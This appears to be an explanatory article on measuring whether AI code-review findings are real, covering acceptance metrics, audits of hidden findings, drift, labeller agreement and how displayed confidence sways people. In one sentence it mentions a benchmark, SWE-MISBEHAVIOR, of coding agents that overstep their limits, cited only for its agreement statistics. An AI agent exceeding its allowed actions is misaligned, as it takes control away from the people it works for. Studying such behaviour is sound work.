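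Open threads are just as hard to interpret. Of 15,652 unresolved comments, only 1,056 received a reply. The researchers read 470 of these discussions and found that in 114 the developer had accepted the suggestion but left the thread open. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 that the suggestion was incorrect. A team that counted every open thread as a false finding would mislabel many of them.

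In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) counted a comment as successful only if a later edit addressed it and survived into the merged version. On human-written code, 24.5% of AI comments met this standard, compared with 47.6% of human comments. When a comment included replacement code, developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones.

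The two studies cover different projects and tools, so their definitions may not explain the whole gap between roughly 70% and 25%. But a team comparing vendors' "acceptance rates" should first check that both vendors count the same event. The stricter measure can also undercount useful findings. If a developer abandons a pull request because a comment exposed a serious flaw, the comment counts as a failure.

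### ByteDance's Outdated Rate

A company can measure changes to flagged lines automatically, which makes them attractive for large deployments. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BITSAI-CR*, describe a reviewer at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, with more than 12,000 weekly users. One model looks for violations of 219 rules, and another filters its findings. The researchers track an "Outdated Rate" over one-week windows:

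$$\text{Outdated Rate}=\frac{\text{seen comments whose flagged lines later change}}{\text{all comments the code's author has seen}}\times 100\%$$

A change to any line in the flagged range counts, so a comment that flags 20 lines has more chances to count than one that flags a single line. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that an edit may have nothing to do with the comment.

For Go code, the rate stayed near 15% for the first ten weeks, even though precision, the share of comments that were correct, was rising. The rate reached 26.7% in week 18, while the equivalent rate for ByteDance's human reviewers was 35% to 46%. Precision, which people measured by labelling a sample of comments, peaked at 75%, so many correct comments apparently led to no change.

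A comment can be correct and still unwelcome. In one case, the reviewer flagged an unexplained number, 100, following Go coding standards, and the developer gave the comment a thumbs down. In week 14, ByteDance began removing rules with poor results, which helps explain the later rise in the share of comments developers acted on. Dropping comments that developers usually ignore raises that share even if they treat the remaining comments exactly as before.

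The measure can also rank easy repairs above important ones. Flagged lines changed after 31.5% of comments about spelling errors but only 11.5% of those about SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers send their own commands to a database. The SQL injection figure could come from just 3 of 26 comments, which would be too few to generalise from. Even so, a team that removed rules by their Outdated Rate alone would drop the SQL injection rule and keep the spelling rule.

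Records of hidden findings can show how often flagged lines change without a comment. If lines change within a week for 27% of posted findings and 12% of hidden ones, the comments can't be responsible for all 27%. The 15-point difference is only a rough estimate of their effect, because posted findings have higher scores and are more likely to be real. Withholding a small random share of findings that pass the cutoff would give a fairer comparison, though it would also hide some real bugs.

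### Labels that developers had to enter

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied an early deployment of a GPT-4 reviewer on three projects at Beko, a Turkish maker of home appliances. Developers had to give every comment a status before they could merge a change. They labelled 73.8% of 1,408 comments "resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% "won't fix".

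Requiring a label produces an answer for every comment, but people may choose "resolved" just to get past the form quickly. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The share of comments labelled "resolved" ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another. The researchers counted 88 commits between the tool's comments and the first human comments, and 69 after that, compared with about 1,040 "resolved" labels. A single commit can address several comments, so these counts neither confirm the labels nor show that they are wrong.

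Meanwhile, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. It increased in two projects and fell by about half in the third. The study had no comparison group, and much of it took place in summer, when many developers were on holiday. Even if the tool caused the delay, developers could have spent the extra time fixing real bugs or dismissing false ones. Neither the closing time nor a label that developers may have chosen for convenience shows which.

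### Evidence that a problem is gone

Alenezi (2026) argues in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* that neither a closed thread nor a changed line proves that someone repaired the problem. In the paper's example, a function should reject every quantity below 1 but accepts −3. A developer reformats the flagged line, so the line has changed but the function still accepts −3. The next edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third edit moves the check into another function and fixes the problem, but a later change to that function lets zero through again.

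To measure such errors, Alenezi wrote small Python programs with 12 kinds of bug and six or seven hidden tests for each. Scripts combined cosmetic edits, partial fixes, full fixes and later regressions into 441 histories. The histories contained 1,284 versions to assess, and the bug was still present in 631.

The table compares ways to decide whether a problem is fixed. "Rerun" means software repeats the tests whenever the code they depend on changes.

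| Method | Present problems called fixed | Returning problems caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged line has changed | 73% | 5% |
| Three tests, stopping after they first pass | 30% | 0% |
| Reviewer's own example only, with reruns | 37% | 45% |
| Three tests, with reruns | 11% | 80% |

The three tests were unusually well chosen because they came from the same hidden set that defined a correct fix. In a second experiment, one AI agent wrote three tests after seeing only the comment and the original code, and another wrote the tests that defined a correct fix. With reruns, the error rate was 13%, and the three tests caught 88% of returning problems.

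Alenezi concludes that a claim that a finding is resolved should come with the version of the code, the checks and their results, and a list of the functions and settings on which the checks depended. If any of those change, the tool should run the checks again. If the checks can't run because someone renamed a function, the status should become "undetermined". This approach gave the same answers as repeating the checks after every edit, with 34% fewer test runs. It still took longer overall, because the tests were so small that running them took less time than the record-keeping.

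The histories were artificial, and Alenezi chose how many contained cosmetic edits or partial fixes, so the 73% doesn't measure how often real GitHub threads are closed with the bug unfixed. The experiment does show how a changed line can mislead, and the paper includes a plan for studying real pull requests.

A team also needs to record whether a finding was real separately from whether anyone fixed it, because calibration depends only on whether the problem existed. If the memory leak is real but the developer's fix doesn't work, the finding scored at 85 still counts as correct, but the thread should stay open.

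### Findings that nobody marked

Anthropic reports that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. That percentage is the share of findings that are false multiplied by the share of false findings that engineers mark. In the running example, 36% of the posted findings are false. If engineers marked one in 40 of those, they would mark only 0.9% of all posted findings.

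Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether anyone checked the unmarked findings. Explicit feedback is scarce elsewhere. Sun and colleagues found votes too sparse to use as more than supplementary evidence, and Beko collected ratings for only 38 pull requests. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, fewer than 7% of unresolved comments got a reply. If Anthropic's engineers marked false findings at that rate, marks on 1% of all findings would mean that about 15% were false.

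This is an illustration, not an estimate, since marking a finding may take less effort than writing a reply. The true error rate could also be below 1%. A random check of unmarked findings would help. If the team checked 100 and all were real, it could be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of unmarked findings are false.

### Auditing what the cutoff hides

Developers react only to findings they see, so acceptance data can't measure how many real problems the cutoff hides, and a team can score better on it by hiding more of them. In the example, raising the cutoff from 80 to 90 increases the precision of posted findings from 64% to 70% but lowers recall from 71% to 47%. A dashboard of developers' reactions would show only the gain in precision.

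With the cutoff at 80, 52 of the 200 suppressed findings are real problems. A team that labeled a random 50 of the 200 would expect to find 13 real ones, and would multiply by four to estimate the total. Chance alone could easily produce any count from 8 to 18, which would put the estimated total between 32 and 72 and estimated recall between 80% and 64%. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a serious problem but too small to measure recall precisely.

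The team can also sample more heavily just below the cutoff, where a small change to the cutoff would affect decisions. Suppose it labels 40 of the 100 findings scored 65 and only 10 of the 100 scored 25. Each real finding in the sample then counts as 2.5 findings if it scored 65 and as 10 if it scored 25. Without these weights, the audit would overstate the share of hidden findings that are real.

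A log makes such an audit possible but doesn't replace it. Asada and colleagues point out that their counts of withheld findings don't show whether Kleene was right to withhold them. They examined 12 withheld candidates that cited a rule. In five of them, the reviewer had judged that the rule applied but the change could wait.

### Comparing findings with later bug fixes

An audit of suppressed findings still misses bugs that never became candidates. To check for those, a team can take bugs that surfaced later, run the reviewer on the changes that introduced them, and count how many it reports.

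Linux kernel developers often add a "Fixes:" tag to a repair, naming the earlier change that introduced the bug. The developers of Sashiko, an AI reviewer for the kernel, tested it on 1,000 recent bugs identified through these tags. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reports that Sashiko found 53% of them using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure had been in the low 30s a few months earlier, with older models and prompts.

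Human reviewers missed every one of these bugs because the sample includes only bugs that got past them. The test leaves out bugs that people caught during review, so it can't show whether Sashiko is better than human reviewers overall. It also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Gushchin adds that some bugs in the sample may be impossible to spot by reading the code, which would make finding 100% of them impossible.

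Recall also has to be weighed against false findings, which are harder to count. The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* page puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of them as a grey area. *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) recounts a dispute over another figure, a hit rate of about 60%. The kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes objected that the figure counted reviews instead of individual comments. If 100 reviews contain five comments each and 60 of them each include exactly one real bug, the hit rate is 60% per review but only 12% per comment.

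In *False positive identification rate*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026) points out that a developer may believe a convincing false finding and introduce a new bug while "fixing" it. A test based on old bugs can't detect this because nobody acts on the findings in such a test.

When a bug is discovered late, good records can show why review didn't prevent it. If the bug was never a candidate finding, the reviewer needs better instructions or context. If it was a candidate but was hidden because it scored 65, either the score was too low or the cutoff was too high. If the finding was posted and the developer ignored it, a lower cutoff wouldn't have helped. The team needs the saved results of the original run to tell these cases apart, because Sashiko, like other AI reviewers, can report different bugs when it reviews the same change again.

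### Detecting drift

Drift means that scores, or their relation to real problems, change over time. A team can see some signs immediately, such as a jump in the number of candidates per change or in the share above the cutoff, but can't tell the cause from these alone. If the share of candidates scoring above 80 rises from 50% to 65%, the code may have got worse, or the scorer may be giving higher scores to similar candidates.

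Rescoring a saved set of findings every week helps separate these explanations. If their scores rise, the scorer changed, possibly because the provider updated the model. If they stay the same, the change probably came from the new code or from the reviewer that produces the candidates.

Checking whether the scores are still accurate requires new labels. At ByteDance, people label up to 10% of comments each day, and the team compiles the results weekly. The team compares each rule with benchmarks of about 65% precision and a 25% Outdated Rate over 14 days, and considers dropping rules whose comments are correct but seldom lead to changes.

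The sample size determines how small a change the team can detect. In the example, 64% of posted findings are real, so a weekly sample of 50 should contain about 32 real findings. A count below 25 would rarely happen by chance. If precision fell to 35%, as in the earlier example with a lower base rate, the sample would contain about 18 real findings, and the team would probably notice within a week. If precision fell to 55%, the count would drop below 25 in only about one week in five. The team could detect that smaller fall about two times in three by pooling four weeks of labels and checking for fewer than 114 real findings out of 200.

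Some events should prompt a review of the cutoff before any measurement looks wrong:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New model, scoring prompt or type of context | Rescore the saved findings and label new ones from both sides of the cutoff |
| New programming language, repository or coding assistant | Label a separate sample from that source |
| Precision below the chosen limit | Look for the cause, then refit the correction and choose a new cutoff |
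| More than 18 real problems in an audit of 50 hidden findings | Check whether a lower cutoff would reduce total cost |
| A change in the harm from missed bugs or false comments | Recalculate the required probability from the new costs |

If developers start accepting fewer findings, the team should label more of them, but it shouldn't change the cutoff for that reason alone. Developers may be ignoring correct comments because a deadline is close, and raising the cutoff would then hide real bugs without making the remaining comments more reliable. When the team changes the cutoff, it should record the date and the old value, so that later audits compare each finding with the cutoff that applied when the reviewer produced it.

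## Human labels and human trust in the number

Someone has to judge a sample of a reviewer's findings to measure how often they are real. Developers make a similar judgement whenever a tool shows them a finding with a score beside it. The score can sway both judgements, and if it sways the people labelling the sample, their labels will make the score look more accurate than it is.

In the running example, 70% of the findings scored 95 are real. Suppose the labellers can see the score and, out of every 100 such findings, mark 10 of the 30 false ones as real because the score is high. The measured share of real findings rises to 80%, and the reviewer's overconfidence appears to be 15 points instead of 25.

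### Labelling without the score

A team can keep the score out of the labels with a procedure like this:

1. Write down what counts as real, with examples, and ask separately whether the problem is worth fixing.
2. Draw a random sample from each score range, including findings that the cutoff hides.
3. Remove the score, the severity label and any sign of whether the tool posted the finding, then shuffle the order.
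4. Have two people label each finding independently as real, false or undecided, and note how sure they are.
5. Measure how often their labels agree.
6. Have the two discuss their disagreements. If they still disagree, a third person decides or the team runs a test.

The written definition usually needs a trial run. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had three people sort developers' reasons for accepting or rejecting code changes. With the first set of category definitions, agreement was below 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. After the team refined the definitions, agreement on a new sample was about 0.75.

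Agreement between labelers has to be measured on their first, independent labels, because they will always agree once they have resolved their differences. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI systems such as robots, two experts scored responses separately, and the researchers calculated agreement before the experts settled on shared labels.

The discussion still helps correct mistakes, for example when only one of the two developers knows that a timer clears the stored login data.

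### Measuring agreement

Two people who each call most findings real will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is the share of findings on which the two people's labels match, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the share that would be expected to match if each person used each label as often as they actually did, but at random. Suppose two developers label 100 findings. They agree that 50 are real and 30 are false, and each calls ten findings real that the other calls false. *P<sub>o</sub>* is 0.80. Each developer called 60% of the findings real, so *P<sub>e</sub>* is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

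This is slightly below 0.60, which *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives as a common minimum for strong agreement. The paper adds that many texts require 0.80.

Kappa can be very low when one label is rare, even if the labelers usually agree. If two developers label 100 high-scoring findings, agree that 90 are real, and each reject a different five, they agree 90% of the time but kappa is −0.05. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports kappas just below zero for this reason in categories where violations were rare.

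The low kappa is still informative, because the two developers never labeled the same finding false. A team should therefore report the counts along with kappa, and calculate kappa over the whole score range, where both labels are common.

Published rates of agreement on code review comments depend heavily on the question asked. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 comments into bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Raw agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. If the three labels were equally common, these figures would correspond to kappas of about 0.22 and 0.63.

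Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the same comments, and its labels for bugs mostly matched the human majority's. Many of its errors were bugs that it labelled as valid suggestions. These errors fall on the boundary between whether a problem exists and whether it matters, so the labelling procedure has a separate question for each.

Other studies report much higher agreement on easier questions. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), two people labelled 200 comments and a third settled their disagreements. Kappa between the human labels and GPT-5.1's was 0.86 for the type of comment and 1.0 for civility. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B's labels for 100 comments with labels agreed on by two people. Kappa was 0.85 for relevance and 0.64 for clarity. A model that can classify comments this well could save labelling time,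 but a polite, relevant comment can still describe a bug that doesn't exist.

Labelling errors also distort calibration. If labellers wrongly reject 10% of real findings and wrongly accept 10% of false ones, a group in which 95% of findings are real would appear to be 86% real (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). A perfectly calibrated score of 95 would then look nine points too high. When both errors are equally common, they pull every measured share towards 50%.

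### What a sample size buys

If 35 of 50 labelled findings are real, the measured share is 70%. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true share:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the measured share, *n* is the number of findings, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table shows the interval for several sample sizes when 70% of the labelled findings are real.

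| Real findings | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% | 37 points |
| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% | 25 points |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% | 18 points |
| 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% | 13 points |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% | 9 points |

Fifty labels are enough to show that a score of 95 is too high, because 95% is far outside the interval, but not enough to show whether the findings meet a required probability of 65%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many labels, and each score range needs its own labels. Labelling 50 findings in each of four ranges, with two people per finding, takes 400 judgements.

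The formula also assumes the findings are independent. If the 50 findings come from only ten pull requests, and several repeat the same misunderstanding of one library, the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. A team can reduce this problem by limiting how many findings it takes from each pull request.

Once there are several hundred labels, their quality starts to matter more than their number. In the earlier example, labelling errors moved a measured share by nine points. With 400 labels, the sampling margin of error is less than five points, so settling the hard cases with a test may help more than labelling another 400.

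### Labels from experts who disagree

Even careful experts may not give a team a reliable standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of 92 pairs. The estimate for human experts was 77%.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each group of proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each benchmark label records which of two proposals one researcher preferred, where that researcher scored them at least two points apart and reported strong confidence after the discussion. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

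A model could therefore predict other experts' judgments as well as a human does and still fail to match almost a quarter of the labels. The gap between the model's 60% and the humans' 77% is also uncertain. If the pairs were independent, the interval would run from about 50% to 69% for the model and from about 67% to 85% for humans, whose figure is based on 85 pairs. The pairs were not fully independent, since a proposal could appear in up to ten of them.

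Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. Across all judgements, agreement with the researchers in the other discussion pair was 53% before the discussion and 49% after. Among judgements made with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%, but only 65 comparisons remained in that group, so chance may explain part of the rise.

Keeping only confident labels can also make the reviewer's scores look better calibrated than they are. The findings that experts can't settle are likely to be the hard ones, where models tend to be most overconfident. The team should keep those findings in the count as unverified.

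Baig and colleagues also looked at why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct both. But 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

Code reviewers have an advantage here because they can often run a program to check whether a bug exists. They have no such test for whether a minor bug is worth fixing, so labels for that question may be more like these research preferences.

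### What people infer from an explanation

A tool that shows no score still gives developers an impression of how reliable a finding is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people that tested how accurate such impressions are. Participants read a question, a model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw.

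With ordinary explanations, people's estimates of whether an answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. The models' hidden confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. People also overestimated how accurate the multiple-choice answers were.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference small enough to be due to chance. A detailed description of a bug that doesn't exist could mislead a developer in the same way.

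These results are a good reason to show some measure of confidence. In a second set of experiments, each explanation opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the responses in which this wording matched the model's hidden confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

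However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, whereas a developer who doubts a finding can inspect the code. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old. The useful signal came from token probabilities, and a stated confidence that is nearly always 95 could not provide it.

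### When high confidence is a bad sign

A confidence score can also mislead. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 people without specialist training and four AI models to identify AI-generated photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods. The people and models rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The models' averages ranged from 6.4 to 6.8, and the people averaged 5.18.

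The table compares accuracy at a lower confidence level with accuracy at level 7. The last column is the AUROC, as a percentage, for separating synthetic images from real ones.

| Judge | Accuracy at lower confidence | Accuracy at 7 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65% | 29% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 51% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 55% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL | 66% | 21% | 61% |

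People were more accurate when they felt surer, which supports asking labellers how sure they are. Three of the four models ranked the images better than people did, even though the models were less accurate when they reported the highest confidence.

Both results are possible because the ranking combines the verdict with the confidence. An image that a model labels real with confidence 5 ranks as more suspicious than one it labels real with confidence 7, and an image it labels synthetic ranks as more suspicious than either. The models never labeled a real photograph synthetic, but they labeled many synthetic images real with high confidence.

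The mix of images also makes the models look worse. People judged equal numbers of real and synthetic images, while six-sevenths of the images the models judged were synthetic. GPT-5.1 was right on 42% of that set, but would have been right on about 66% of an evenly mixed one. For the same reason, the expected calibration errors, 0.32 to 0.54 for the models and 0.20 for people, are not fairly comparable.

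A team can check for this problem by plotting accuracy against confidence separately for "real" and "false" verdicts. If a validator's most confident rejections are its least accurate, a rule that deletes confidently rejected findings will discard reports of real bugs.

### How a displayed score changes people's own confidence

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) notes that showing the AI's confidence is a common way to help people decide when to rely on it. This works best if people can compare the AI's confidence with an accurate sense of their own. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that seeing the AI's confidence changes people's sense of their own.

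In one study, 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age and occupation. Each person made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

During the second stage, people's average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. The effect was small to moderate (Cohen's *d* of 0.42, where 0.5 is conventionally medium), and part of it remained in the third stage, after the AI was gone. People's accuracy didn't improve. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but the correlation disappeared in the second.

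Everyone in the experiment saw the AI's confidence, so there was no comparison group to show how much people's own confidence would have changed with practice alone. But some people who started out surer than the AI became less sure, so the change wasn't simply a general rise in confidence.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A common remedy is to have people judge each case before they see the machine's score, and the experiment also tests this. Participants always recorded their own prediction and confidence before the AI's appeared, so the AI's output on a case could not influence their first judgement of it. Their confidence still shifted from one case to the next.

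When the AI acted as an adviser, people switched to its prediction in 19% of cases, and their final decision disagreed with it in 12%. Switching was often sensible because the AI was more accurate than they were. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by eight points for their first predictions, but by only about three points or less for their final decisions. A developer's confidence after reading a score is therefore partly a copy of that score, and a team shouldn't count it as independent confirmation.

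The effect was weaker when people learned after each case whether they had been right. The shift fell from a *d* of 0.53 to 0.32, and it was no longer statistically significant once the AI was gone. Developers rarely get feedback that quickly in code review, but a team can tell them later which of the findings they dismissed were real.

### Evidence instead of a number

Another option is to show developers why the tool reported a finding. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four displays with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant classified 16 security alerts, four with each display.

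| Display | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the AI's decision | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with an optional reason | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants did worst with the confidence bar alone and best when it came with a reason, so the results favour adding evidence to a score over removing the score. However, novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. The study had no group without AI help, so it can't show whether the bar alone was better than no help. Each person saw only four alerts per display, so one decision changed their accuracy on that display by 25 percentage points.

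Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on code review. Thirty-four people who knew Python, about half of them working developers, reviewed nine pull requests, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject the change. Three came with the recommendation alone, three also included the model's reasons, and three included the reasons and explanations attached to particular lines of code.

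Average trust rose from 3.41 out of 5 with the recommendation alone to 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with line-by-line explanations. Only the increase from 3.41 to 3.99 was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People followed the AI most often, 89% of the time, when they saw reasons without the line-by-line explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanations may have led people to question the recommendation more.

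Higher trust is an improvement only if the recommendations are good enough to justify it, and people who agree with the AI may be agreeing with its mistakes. A flaw in the random assignment also left the pull requests unevenly spread across the three displays. GPT-4o wrote the explanations after making its recommendation, so they were further claims by the same model.

### Showing the measured hit rate

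A tool can also display how often it has been right. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes Microsoft's randomised trial of its own phishing agent, which sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. These analysts also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

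Each analyst's emails included one harmless message that the agent labelled malicious and one attack that it labelled harmless. The researchers had planted these errors and written plausible reasons for them.

| Emails | Analysts with the agent | Analysts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the agent caught: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless emails the agent cleared: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
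| False alarms: analyst was misled | 54% | 48% |
| Attacks the agent missed: analyst also missed them | 46% | 17% |

The analysts did not simply approve the "malicious" verdicts, since the differences in the first and third rows could easily be chance. But they were much more likely to miss an attack if the agent had called it harmless, even though they knew that about one in 20 such verdicts was wrong. Everyone who saw the hit rates also saw the verdicts, so the trial can't show whether the rates reduced the number of missed attacks.

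This reliance also had benefits. The agent called 20 emails harmless, and 19 of them were. Analysts with the agent cleared 21 percentage points more of those 19, so they each raised about four fewer false alarms on average. They also missed an average of 0.29 more attacks. That is about 14 false alarms avoided for each extra missed attack, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than 14 times as harmful as a false alarm.

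The agent also put the emails it labeled malicious first. The comparison with analysts who saw the emails in random order therefore measures the combined effect of the verdicts and the order.

Another group got the sorted emails without being told about the agent. From their results, Bono estimated that roughly 80% of the agent's gain in attacks found per minute came from letting analysts skip the emails it labeled harmless, and the rest came from showing its verdicts and reasons. By analogy, a review tool may get much of the value of a score by using it to order or filter findings, without showing it.

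If a tool does show a number, a measured rate is easier to interpret than a raw score. For findings scored 85 in the running example, the tool could display "44 of 80 similar findings were real". That rate is 55%, with an interval of about 44% to 65%, so a developer can expect many false findings.

The rate could also help developers who trust the tool too little. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of reviewers reported initially trusting pull requests by AI less than those by people. That survey was about code written by AI, but developers may have similar doubts about AI findings.

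A team can test how the displayed number affects developers by randomly showing some the raw score, some the measured rate and some neither, then comparing how many false findings each group accepts and how many real ones it dismisses. The labels that determine which findings are real should come from people who saw neither number.
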